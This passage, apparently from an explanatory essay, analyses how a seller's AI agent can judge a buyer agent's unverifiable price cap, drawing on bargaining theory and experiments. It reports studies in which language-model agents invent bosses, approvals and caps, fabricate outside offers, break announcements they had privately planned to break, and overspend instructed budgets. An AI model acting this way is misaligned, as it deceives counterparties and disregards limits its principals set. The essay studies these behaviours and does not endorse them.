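| 3 times in 13 (equilibrium) | About 18% | 58% | 23.1 |
| 1 time in 5 | None | 100% | 24.4 |
| Never | None | 100% | 24.0 |

In the example, yielding 2 times in 5 instead of 1 in 5 takes the market from no bluffing to universal bluffing. The jump is this sharp because every uncapped buyer has the same costs. If their costs varied, bluffing would rise more gradually.

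The best policy in the table is to yield slightly less often than the equilibrium rate, but no single seller has much reason to follow it. When sellers in general yield 1 time in 5, every claim is true, so a seller that accepts them all earns 10 on each one instead of losing most of those sales. That seller benefits from the others' scepticism while making the problem slightly worse for them. If many sellers do the same, yielding becomes more common and the bluffs return.

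How much a seller's agent should trust a claim therefore depends partly on how other sellers respond to such claims. If they usually give in, the agent should assume that many claims are false and insist on its own terms. If they usually stand firm, a buyer that still says it is locked at 50 is more likely to be telling the truth. Software strengthens this effect because a developer may sell the same negotiating model to thousands of sellers. A buyer that learns how one copy responds then knows how all of them do, and the developer's policy alone can determine how often sellers give in.

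Buyers would gain from limiting their own bluffing if sellers could rely on the limit. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares cheap talk with models in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, tells the receiver the rule, and sticks to it. Such a commitment makes cooperation possible when the two sides' interests conflict too much for cheap talk to work.

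In the running example, a firm with many buying agents could commit to bluffing in just under one in eight of the negotiations where its agent has no cap. More than 2/3 of its claims would then be true, so a seller would do better to yield to every one, and the firm's capped agents and its bluffers would always get their deals. Without the commitment, the firm does better by bluffing in every uncapped negotiation, and the seller has to expect this because it cannot see the firm's instructions. Lin and colleagues also point out that the receiver can always ignore the sender and act on its prior beliefs, so a buyer cannot bluff so often that listening stops being worthwhile.

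### How people respond to claims without proof

People give cheap talk some weight even when, in theory, they should give it none. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) studied it in ultimatum games, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Each side had private information and a chance to discover and punish lies. Both lies about this information and threats that the speaker would have no reason to carry out influenced offers and responses, in the short and long term. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) adds that responders in this experiment who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers, and were more likely to reject the low ones they did get.

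The same researchers had published an earlier experiment of this kind, *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), with 220 business students. Each student played four rounds with the same anonymous partner, dividing sums of $27, $47, $25 and $13. A responder who rejected an offer got a fallback payment of between $1 and $5, and the proposer got nothing. In some groups, responders knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, and in some, proposers knew only that the fallback payment was between $1 and $8. The responder could send a written message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it.

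A proposer who pretended that the sum was small was acting much like a buyer who invents a cap, since both claim to have little to give. Proposers were deceptive in 60 of 440 opportunities and responders in 61, about 14% each. These totals include rounds in which the other side already knew the truth and a lie would have been pointless. Even allowing for that, most of the students who could have lied without penalty did not. Of the proposers' 60 deceptions, 48 were outright lies, while responders usually misled without stating a false figure.

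After the second round, some responders learned how much money there had really been. Only 4 of the 11 proposers whose deception was exposed got their next offer accepted, compared with 11 of the 14 whose deception stayed hidden. The exposed proposers had not become stingier; they offered an average of $12.50, half of the $25. A responder who refused got $5. Responders who had learned of a deception earned an average of $6.45 in that round, while those who had been deceived without finding out earned $11.05.

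A called bluff in this experiment thus destroyed a good deal of surplus, some of it the victim's, as in the model with a 20% loss. The groups were small, and the combined effect of deceiving and being exposed fell just short of statistical significance. Exposed deceivers neither raised their offers nor apologized significantly more than those who had escaped detection.

The prospect of exposure can still reduce lying. In the 2000 experiment, proposers were more deceptive when responders would never learn the size of the sum. *Lying about the price?* (Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2014) reports an experiment in which proposers made an offer and sent a message about its size, which could be false. The responder always saw the message but only sometimes saw the offer. The more likely the responder was to see the offer, the less the messages overstated it. A private sale between AI agents, where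 a false cap can easily stay hidden, is closer to the conditions in which people lied most.

Threats work somewhat differently from claims about private facts, because the speaker can make a threat true by carrying it out. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants in a game worth $20. The first player could share, keeping between $5 and $9, or grab between $15 and $19. After a grab, the second player could accept the remaining $1 to $5 or punish the first by reducing both payoffs to zero. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player chose. Threats made the first player less likely to grab and the second more likely to punish, although a threat should have no effect if the second player cares only about money, because such a player would never punish.

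Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a model of anger. A player who has made a threat expects a fair share, so a grab frustrates them more and makes them more willing to pay to punish it. Tingley and Walter found a similar pattern in an experiment where defenders could threaten potential entrants at no cost. The threats deterred entrants in early periods, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight. But people do not always follow through. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which players carried out only one of the five threats they had the chance to carry out.

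If human threats get their force from anger, evidence from people is little help in predicting whether an AI agent that threatens to walk away will do so. The agent may drop the threat as soon as its instructions favor a deal, or a line in its prompt may make it repeat its position until the talks fail. A seller's agent needs separate evidence on how often such claims from software are false, and it should be wary of using the 14% figure, which comes from students in a laboratory.

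## Estimating how often AI agents' stated constraints are false

A seller's agent that accepts 50 because the buyer's agent says "our limit is locked at 50" can lose money in two ways. The buyer's agent may have invented the limit, or it may have a real limit that it would have broken if the seller's agent had insisted on 70. Experiments suggest that language models often invent limits and much less often break real ones, but both rates vary too much to use in the seller's calculation without adjustment.

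### Invented bosses, approvals and limits

The most direct evidence on invention comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 language models negotiated with one another in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. The others, such as a job offer or a license whose bonus depends on regulatory approval, involve several terms. Each side gets private instructions and up to six rounds of messages.

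GPT-5 then read the transcripts alongside both sides' instructions and counted the lies. The researchers told it to count invented people, approvals and constraints ("my boss said X", "legal requires Y"), false statements about an agent's own cap, budget or fallback option, and false statements about the rules. Vague remarks such as "budget is tight" did not count. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which concerns customer service, uses similar judging rules, under which a made-up approval step is a false claim however politely or technically the agent words it.

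The table gives lies per 100 messages for nine of the models. In the last column, the agents also had a planning aid, extra prompts that made the model summarize the negotiation and plan its tactics before each message.

| Model | Price only | Several terms | Price only, with planning aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 23 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 47 | 6 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 31 | 62 |
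| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because agents bargaining only over price argue from costs, urgency and outside quotes that the other side cannot verify. A seller facing a claimed cap cannot verify it either. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often when there were several terms to negotiate.

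A seller can't use these figures as the probability that a claimed cap is false, because they measure lies per message rather than per claim and include every kind of lie, not just invented caps. Suppose buyers' agents tell 180 lies in 600 messages, or 30 per 100. If 30 of those lies are invented caps and the agents also state 60 real caps, two-thirds of the claimed caps are true, which is the seller's threshold for accepting 50. If 120 of the lies are invented caps and the number of real caps stays the same, only a third of the claims are true and the seller should insist, even though the lie rate hasn't changed.

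The judge also treated the written instructions as the only facts. If an agent's instructions didn't mention a boss, the judge counted any mention of one as a lie. A deployed agent may have a real boss whom its prompt leaves out, so a claim the judge counted as a lie could be true in a company.

The counts also depend on who judges the transcripts. Two human annotators who scored 96 of them agreed only moderately on the number of lies (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers tried eight models as judges and chose GPT-5 because its counts correlated best with the annotators' average (0.755, compared with 0.247 for Claude Opus 4.5). The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers excluded each judge's scores for its own model family, so the order in the table is probably more reliable than the figures themselves.

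In the scenarios with several terms, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3 percentage points more of the surplus on average, which would be about 2 of the 60 in the running example. The estimate covers only negotiations that ended in a mutually beneficial deal, so it leaves out any deal that failed because of a lie.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. In a negotiation between agents running on different models, the buyer repeated a false claim about cost when it explained its position. The seller then turned down a price of 26 and they made no trade, although that price would have gained the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

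### Invented alternatives and leaked limits

An agent can also resist conceding by inventing another offer, which puts similar pressure on the listener and is just as hard to check, though it isn't a self-imposed constraint. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller would sell for $225,000. They ran 100 negotiations per model, with copies of the same model on both sides, and compared the transcripts with those of people who had bargained over the same house.

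o4-mini fabricated an outside option 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. Shah and colleagues don't say whether these are shares of negotiations or of individual turns. In either case they are far below the PieArena rates, probably in part because they cover a single kind of lie. Fabrication was more common when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of comparable homes. With fewer real arguments available, the models may have been readier to make one up.

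In the same experiment, sellers running on three of the models often made the opposite error, revealing their true minimum price early, against their instructions. A stated limit may therefore be true because the agent is bad at bargaining. A leaked limit tends to be worded differently from a bluff, though. A buyer whose true limit is 100 might leak it by saying it can pay up to 100, or bluff by saying it can pay no more than 50.

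### Announcements that agents don't honor

An agent may say "we will walk away at anything above 50" without mentioning any cap. The truth of such a statement depends on what the agent does next. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied announcements of this kind by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding announcement of its action to the others and then privately chose what to do. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, each run 20 times.

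In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do.

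In groups made up of a single model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements. No one model covered that whole range.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 62% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (weakest link) | 97% (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (tragedy of the commons) | 99% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent benefits when the others know what it will do. The Claude agents truthfully announced what they would do every time and got the best possible result.

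Agents that broke their announcements did not always harm the other agents. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements, but the GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each Llama agent scored almost 3 per round, and each GPT-5.2 agent scored 2.

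Where breaches were most common, agents had already included most of them in their private plans. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned more than 90% of their breaches. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to accept a loss to spare the group a larger one, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. The planning prompt asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, and told it that nobody else would see the answer, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

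Models responded differently to announcements. When the other diners announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, as if the announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever the others announced. A lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. In both groups, it earned less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The earnings gaps appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth.

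An agent that takes announcements at face value can lose a lot, but how much depends on the game and the other players. Llama agents were exploited in some groups, but when two of them joined three GPT agents, they came out ahead by 2.85 per round. Claude and GPT-5.2 earned equal amounts in the diner's dilemma, and no pairing in the public-goods or weakest-link games produced a gap above half a point.

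*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested nine models in one-shot versions of the same games. The models broke 56.6% of their announcements on average, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model broke an announcement, its written reasoning usually showed little or no sign that it was doing so.

The researchers assigned those announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argued that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it chose itself. This is not obvious, because a model may be more likely to ignore a statement it never decided to make, and being told "you publicly announced" something is a weak commitment. The assignment may also explain why the models seemed unaware of breaking promises here, when they had so often planned to break them in the repeated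 games.

### How far the games carry over to price bargaining

These games are poor evidence on how often an agent invents a cap. A player in the diner's dilemma gains by breaking an announcement even if nobody believed it, while a buyer that invents a cap gains only if the seller believes it. A stated cap is also a claim about existing instructions, and players in the games make no such claims. The players also know each other's payoffs, whereas the seller doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer.

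They are more informative about whether an agent will carry out a threat to walk away. Suppose a buyer's agent with no real cap has said it will leave rather than pay 70, and the seller insists. Both sides are better off if the buyer pays than if it leaves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports that models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time in cases like this, where they could gain by doing so without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would have come at the group's expense. If agents behave similarly over prices, a seller that holds its price against an empty threat should usually get its sale.

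That assumption is doubtful. A player in these games makes its final choice in private, but a buyer concedes in front of the seller, with its earlier refusals still in the conversation. A language model might therefore be more inclined to stay consistent and keep refusing.

Agents may break their announcements more or less often as a game is repeated. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after the agents had seen what everyone did. It still ordered the expensive dish, but had begun to admit that it would. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose over time from 10% to more than 30%. A one-off sale between strangers is closest to the first round. In that round, all three models broke at least 90% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, while their rates in the weakest-link game were 0%, 57%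 and 72%.

### Real limits that the agent breaks

A buyer's agent may truthfully report that its principal instructed it to pay no more than 50, but the seller can still get 70 if the agent doesn't follow that instruction.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by having nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and a plain instruction to reject any offer above it. The researchers set the budget at five levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost.

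| Buyer's model | Deals over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% |
| o3 | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% |

No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so the rates at the three tighter budget levels must have been higher than these averages, by about two-thirds if each level counted equally. Despite instructions never to sell below cost, sellers did so in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases, most often when the buyer's budget was very low. At the lowest budget, any sale had to break at least one side's limit, and the weaker models sometimes agreed to one anyway.

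A true instruction may therefore not tie a language model's hands. Let q be the probability that an agent with a real cap breaks it when the seller insists on 70, and let p still be the probability that the cap is real. Insisting now also pays off when the cap is real but the agent breaks it, so the seller should accept 50 only if

10 > 30(1 − p) + 30pq, which means p(1 − q) > 2/3

| Chance that the agent breaks a real cap (q) | How likely the cap must be to be real |
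|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 3% | 69% |
| 12% | 76% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 33% or more | The seller should never accept 50 |

For the better models, the correction is small. If an agent would break its cap a third of the time, the cap gives its principal no bargaining advantage, even if the seller is certain the cap exists. This assumes the buyer's principal honors the deal and the payment goes through.

PieArena seems more reassuring, since 95% to 100% of each model's deals without the planning aid were at least as good as its fallback option. But the researchers had already screened out models that failed to walk away from an impossible deal. Also, a deal worse than the fallback hurts the principal, whereas paying 70 for an item worth 100 benefits the principal even if it breaks a cap. An agent that reasons about its principal's interests therefore has more reason to break a cap than to accept a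 bad deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, accordingly counts the two failures separately.

Some of the bad deals in PieArena look like arithmetic mistakes. Four of the 13 models fell below 99%, and these were the only four that usually miscalculated the value of their own deals in the scenarios with several terms. GPT-4.1 calculated the value correctly 5% of the time. In the price-only scenario, which required little arithmetic, no model fell below 99%. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off. Newer models may therefore rarely break a simple price cap by accident. None of these experiments tested whether they would break one on purpose because the deal is a good one.

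### Why a single base rate would mislead

Averaging these results into one figure for "AI agents" would hide how widely they vary. o4-mini told 6 lies per 100 messages in one kind of negotiation and 47 in another. The planning aid cut GPT-5's rate from 29 to 13 when price was the only issue, but raised it from 20 to 29 when the agents negotiated several terms. A seller's agent usually doesn't know which model it is facing, let alone what other software surrounds that model or whether the model's principal told it to bluff. Shi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rates in *When Agents Lie* as estimates for deployed systems.

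The rates would also change once sellers started to rely on them, because buyers bluff more when sellers are more trusting.

But a seller may not need an exact rate. Suppose again that 20% of buyers are capped and all of them say so. The table shows how the share of claims that are true depends on the share of uncapped buyers who also claim a cap.

| Uncapped buyers who claim a cap | Claims that are true | Accept a claimed cap of 50? | Accept a claimed cap of 65? |
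|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 45% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 33% | No | Yes |
| 100% | 20% | No | Yes |

A seller should accept a claimed cap of 65 at every rate in the table. The base rate matters when the buyer claims a cap of 50, and the decision then depends mainly on whether more than one in eight uncapped buyers would bluff. More than one in eight would bluff if agents invent caps even half as often as the worse models in PieArena told lies of any kind.

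## Choosing a reply, and what to do when the other side holds out

So far the seller's agent has had to choose between accepting 50 and insisting on 70, but some other replies work reasonably well whether or not the buyer's cap is real. For example, the agent can ask for evidence, though this only helps if the buyer can prove its limit.

### Asking who can lift the limit

The seller's agent has the least to lose by asking who set the limit and requesting that this person consider a price of 70. This takes a message and may cause some delay, but it doesn't put the sale at risk.

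Suppose ten buyers claim they can't pay more than 50. Five have caps that nobody will lift, three have caps that their principals would raise to 70 on request, and two are bluffing. If the seller insists on 70 from the start, it sells to the three with adjustable caps and the two bluffers, earning an average of 15 per buyer. If it first asks the buyers to request a higher cap, three principals agree and the other seven buyers report a refusal. Five of those seven refusals (71%) are genuine, which is above the two-thirds the seller needs before accepting 50. By accepting, it earns an average of 16, only slightly more than by insisting, but makes ten sales instead of five.

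The question does little to expose bluffers, because an agent can invent a consultation as easily as a cap. If four agents have firm caps and three are bluffing, only 57% of the refusals would be genuine, and the seller should keep insisting. The question does let a bluffer concede without admitting the bluff, since it can pretend that its principal has relented.

In their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury describe a related trick, which they call ambiguous authority. A negotiator reaches an apparently firm agreement, then announces that a superior has to approve it, which gives the negotiator a second chance to ask for more. Fisher and Ury advise finding out how much authority the other side has before bargaining begins. If a superior still appears late, they would treat the agreement as a draft that binds neither side. Under the same rule, a seller's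 agent could return to 75 if the buyer's agent comes back from its principal with 45.

The question is useless when nobody can reach the principal, as in Project Deal. The buyer's agent may ask the same question in return, so a developer should decide in advance what the seller's agent may reveal about its limits.

### Accepting the price and changing other terms

The seller can accept a price of 50 and ask for something else in return, such as having the buyer collect the item. Suppose this saves the seller 8 and costs the buyer 3. The seller then gains 18 from the sale and the buyer gains 47. Accepting on these terms is better than insisting on 70 if the cap is more than 40% likely to be real. If the seller got nothing in return, that threshold would be 67%.

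The reason for a cap can suggest which terms to try. A buyer with only 50 left in this quarter's budget might pay 50 now and 20 in January. If a principal set the cap because it doesn't trust software with large sums, the principal might approve a second payment itself.

Some sales have no terms to trade except the price, and when there are others, the buyer's agent may lack the authority to agree to them. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing two employees, Alice and Carol, negotiated over who would take on a task. Some offered favors beyond the staffing decision they were there to make. One agent, running on Qwen3.8-flash, considered what it could offer to get the other employee to give way. Another noted that its offer was "a commitment on Carol's behalf" and judged it modest enough to make. Other agents declined the task and promised their employee's help to whoever got it. A seller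 that accepts a price of 50 in exchange for next year's order should therefore check that the buyer's principal has agreed to place that order.

An agent that trades price against other terms also has to calculate their combined value correctly. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents settled both a quantity and a payment. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. A developer can prevent most such mistakes by having ordinary code calculate the seller's profit before the agent accepts a contract.

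### Offering a menu

A buyer who is bluffing about a cap can send the same message as a buyer who really has one, but only the bluffer can pay more than the cap. The seller can use this difference by offering two packages and letting the buyer choose, a technique economists call screening.

For example, the seller could offer the item for 68 with delivery this week, or for 50 with delivery in two months. A buyer that really is limited to 50 has to take the slow package. A bluffer can take either, and will pay 68 if the wait would reduce the item's value to it by more than the 18 it would save. Suppose the item is worth 100 to every buyer if it arrives this week and 80 if it arrives in two months. The bluffer gains 32 from the fast package and 30 from the slow one, so it pays 68. The capped buyer gains 30 from the slow package, when it would have gained nothing from a seller that insisted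 on 70.

The table compares four replies when 20% of buyers have a real cap of 50 and all buyers claim to have one.

| Reply | Sales made | Seller's average gain | Average gain of both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 50 | 100% | 10 | 60 |
| Accept 50 if the buyer collects the item | 100% | 18 | 65 |
| Insist on 70 | 80% | 24 | 48 |
| Offer 68 fast or 50 slow | 100% | 24.4 | 56 |

The figures for insisting don't include the loss from exposing a bluff. If exposure destroys a fifth of the surplus, as in the earlier example, insisting earns the seller only 19.2. The menu largely avoids this loss, because a bluffer that chooses the fast package can say its principal will pay more for speed.

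A menu works only if the difference in price is smaller than what the delay would cost a bluffer, and the seller often has to guess that figure. If a quarter of the bluffers didn't mind waiting, those bluffers would take the slow package along with the capped buyers, and the seller's average gain would fall to 20.8, less than it could get by insisting.

The seller also has to stick to the menu. Once a buyer has chosen slow delivery, the seller may see no harm in shipping the item right away, but if buyers come to expect this, none will pay 68. The delay is also wasteful. It costs an honest buyer 20, and its only purpose is to stop other buyers from pretending to be in the same position. Slow delivery that saves the seller money wastes less and is easier to stick to.

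### Restating the offer

The seller's agent can decline to discuss the cap. It might reply that its price is 70, that similar items have sold for about that much, and that it is willing to close today.

Fisher and Ury recommend something similar against what they call lock-in tactics. In an example they borrow from Schelling, two trucks loaded with dynamite are heading toward each other on a single-lane road, and one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window. The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't see him do it. A negotiator can therefore weaken a lock-in by treating the announced position as only a goal, or by making a joke of it. Fisher and Ury advise against letting the commitment become the central issue, because that makes it harder for the other side to back down.

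This is good advice against a bluffer. But if the cap is real, repeating the price of 70 loses the sale, even if the wording is polite.

A seller could also accept only numerical offers, so that the buyer's agent cannot mention a cap. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested negotiations without natural language and found that the change favored buyers or sellers depending on which company made the model. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's more capable Gemini models shifted in the seller's favor. Allowing only numerical offers would also prevent an honest buyer from explaining its limit or suggesting other terms.

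### Making a final offer, or leaving

A seller that makes a final offer is also claiming a constraint, and the buyer has as much reason to doubt it. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* models threats to leave unless the other side accepts a demand. These threats are credible in the model because some negotiators really are bound to carry them out and others can imitate them. Giving one party the option to set a deadline leads to a single, efficient outcome and shifts bargaining power toward that party. An agent that announces a final offer and then keeps negotiating loses this advantage, and if the developer runs many copies of the agent, other buyers may learn that its final offers aren't final.

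The seller should also choose its final price carefully, since it won't be able to lower it later. Suppose half of the buyers could raise their limit without losing anything, while the rest would lose 35 by raising it. A final offer of 70 sells only to the first group and earns the seller 15 on average, while a final offer of 60 sells to both groups and earns 20.

Leaving makes sense if the seller has another sale worth more than this buyer's terms. It may also prompt a bluffing buyer to return with a better offer. But if a seller's agent leaves to test a claim and then returns to accept 50, it shows the buyer that its departures are weak evidence that it will refuse an offer.

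### What it costs to disbelieve everyone

A developer might have the seller's agent ignore all claims of a cap because they are so easy to invent. If 20 out of 100 buyers have a real cap of 50, the seller would then lose 20 sales, costing the seller 200 in total and the buyers 1,000. Because the buyers bear most of the loss, the seller has less reason to avoid it than a market operator would.

A seller that rejects a real cap loses more the closer that cap is to its asking price. If the 20 buyers have a real cap of 65 and the other 80 falsely claim the same cap, a seller that rejects every claim on principle and insists on 70 earns 2,400, while one that believes every claim earns 2,500.

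### When the buyer keeps holding out

If the buyer's agent hears all this and still says it cannot pay more than 50, its persistence may be evidence that the cap is real, because a bluffer also loses something by waiting.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes bargaining in which each side might be an obstinate type, meaning it never accepts less than a fixed demand. A buyer with a cap that nobody will lift is one example. A flexible party would accept less, but can gain by imitating an obstinate one. If it admits to being flexible while its opponent does not, it has in effect lost.

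Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, set out a simplified version. Two parties, i and j, demand shares ai and aj of the surplus that add up to more than the whole. At every moment, each party either holds out or gives in and takes what the other's demand leaves. Waiting reduces the value of a deal to party i at rate ri, so a higher r means less patience.

If party i thought that j was about to give in, it would wait. If it thought that j never would, it would give in at once. In equilibrium, j gives in at a rate that leaves i indifferent between the two. Call this rate λj. By giving in now, i gets 1 − aj. Waiting for a short time dt costs it ri(1 − aj)dt. During that time, j gives in with probability λj dt, and i then gets ai instead of 1 − aj, an improvement of ai + aj − 1. Setting the cost equal to the expected benefit gives

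ri(1 − aj) = λj(ai + aj − 1)

and therefore

λj = ri(1 − aj) / (ai + aj − 1)

The rate at which a party gives in depends on its opponent's impatience, not its own, because its behavior has to keep the opponent indifferent between giving in and holding out.

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of the surplus of 60, so the buyer asks for a price of 64 and the seller asks for 76. Suppose also that each loses value at a rate of 0.1 per day. Giving in earns either side 24, so waiting costs it 2.4 a day, and winning would earn it another 12. Each side therefore gives in at a rate of 2.4/12, or 0.2 per day.

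Suppose that the buyer has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the seller a 1% chance. As flexible buyers give in, the probability that a buyer still holding out is obstinate rises from 10% to 27% after five days and 74% after ten. After 11.5 days, every flexible buyer would have given in. At the same rate, it would take 23 days for every flexible seller to give in.

These two times have to match. Once a flexible seller knows that the buyer is obstinate, it has no reason to wait any longer. The seller therefore has to start by giving in with some probability, high enough to put the two sides level. If it gives in at once with probability 0.9, a seller that doesn't do so has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the same as the buyer. In general, when party i is the weaker one and zi and zj are the initial chances of obstinacy, i gives in at once with probability

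1 − zi × zj^(−λi/λj)

which is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9 in this case.

In this equilibrium, a flexible buyer expects to gain 34.8 and a flexible seller 24. If both had been equally likely to be obstinate, each would have expected only 24, and delay would have used up most of the remaining 12.

### Why a greedier demand can be weaker

A party that demands more also becomes weaker in this model. In the running example, the buyer demands a price of 50 and the seller 70. The seller would get 10 by giving in, so a day's delay costs it 1. The buyer would get 30, so a day's delay costs it 3. Each side would get 20 more if the other gave in. The buyer therefore gives in at a rate of 1/20 per day and the seller at 3/20.

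If the buyer again has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the seller 1%, the buyer is now the weaker party, despite being ten times as likely to be obstinate, and gives in at once with probability 0.54. If 20% of buyers have a real cap, as in the earlier examples, the two sides are almost evenly matched, and the buyer gives in at once with probability 0.07.

This is more encouraging for the seller than the earlier choice between accepting 50 and losing the sale, because the seller can hold out for a while and still accept 50 later. But the seller shouldn't follow a fixed schedule. If an agent always gives in on the third day, a bluffer that has dealt with another copy of that agent will wait three days. The model's equilibrium avoids this because neither side can predict exactly when the other will give in.

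The seller's position also depends on the small chance that it is obstinate too. If buyers were certain that it was flexible, it would give in immediately under the formula. A developer that advertises an agent as always closing the deal could therefore hurt its own customers. An agent that drops its price from 70 to 65 also reveals that it is flexible, and under the model's strict assumptions, it would soon have to give up the rest. Real negotiators often trade small concessions without giving up everything, so the model probably overstates the danger.

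As obstinate types become very rare on both sides, delay disappears and patience determines the outcome. Abreu and Gul found that if many kinds of obstinate demand are possible, each side's share becomes inversely proportional to its impatience. A seller that loses 5% a day would get two-thirds of the surplus when bargaining with a buyer that loses 10% a day, so the price would be 80.

### A laboratory test

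Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), also titled *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in an experiment where some bargainers were obstinate by design. The other subjects imitated the obstinate demands, as the theory predicts, though some instead opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with an obstinate opponent's. However, subjects made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

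A seller's agent that faces people, or software that behaves like them, should therefore expect bluffers to hold out longer than the formulas suggest, so a long holdout would be weaker evidence of a real cap. Embrey and colleagues consider the model most useful where people understand well why some bargainers are obstinate. That is rarely the case with AI agents, because their counterparties don't know how many of them have hard limits or where those limits are.

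### What patience means for software

Waiting doesn't hurt a buyer's agent, though it may hurt the agent's principal a good deal. The agent can repeat a hundred times in a minute that it is locked at 50, and the hundredth message is hardly better evidence than the first. Its persistence becomes informative only once the delay starts to hurt its principal, for example because the principal needs the item by Friday. If the seller can wait, the seller's agent may therefore learn more by answering once a day than by answering instantly.

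*When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes a principal's economic patience, its real cost of delay, from the strategic patience that it writes into its agent's prompt. The paper reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about demand for the product. Strategic patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design explained in how the two sides split the surplus. Model capability, the type of buyer and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. The small effect of who made the first offer fits Abreu and Gul's prediction that the details of the bargaining procedure stop mattering when both sides can make offers frequently.

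A principal can thus change its agent's patience by editing a number, and the reputation model shows how much the principal could gain. Suppose the seller faces the buyer that demands 50 and has a 20% chance of being obstinate. If the seller believes delay costs this buyer 5% a day instead of 10%, the seller becomes the weaker party and gives in at once with probability 0.89.

The seller has to believe that the buyer can wait, though. In the supply-chain experiment, the prompts disclosed each side's discount factor (how much of a deal's value remains from one round to the next), so neither agent could lie about it. In an ordinary negotiation, "we can wait as long as it takes" is another claim that the other side can't check. A principal that makes its agent more patient than the principal is may just end up with longer talks. In the experiment, the best setting varied with the model and with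 whether it was buying or selling.

The agents in this experiment took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the experiment's assumptions about losses from delay, this destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. But longer talks did not always mean worse bargaining. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the surplus before subtracting losses from delay, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and captured 91%.

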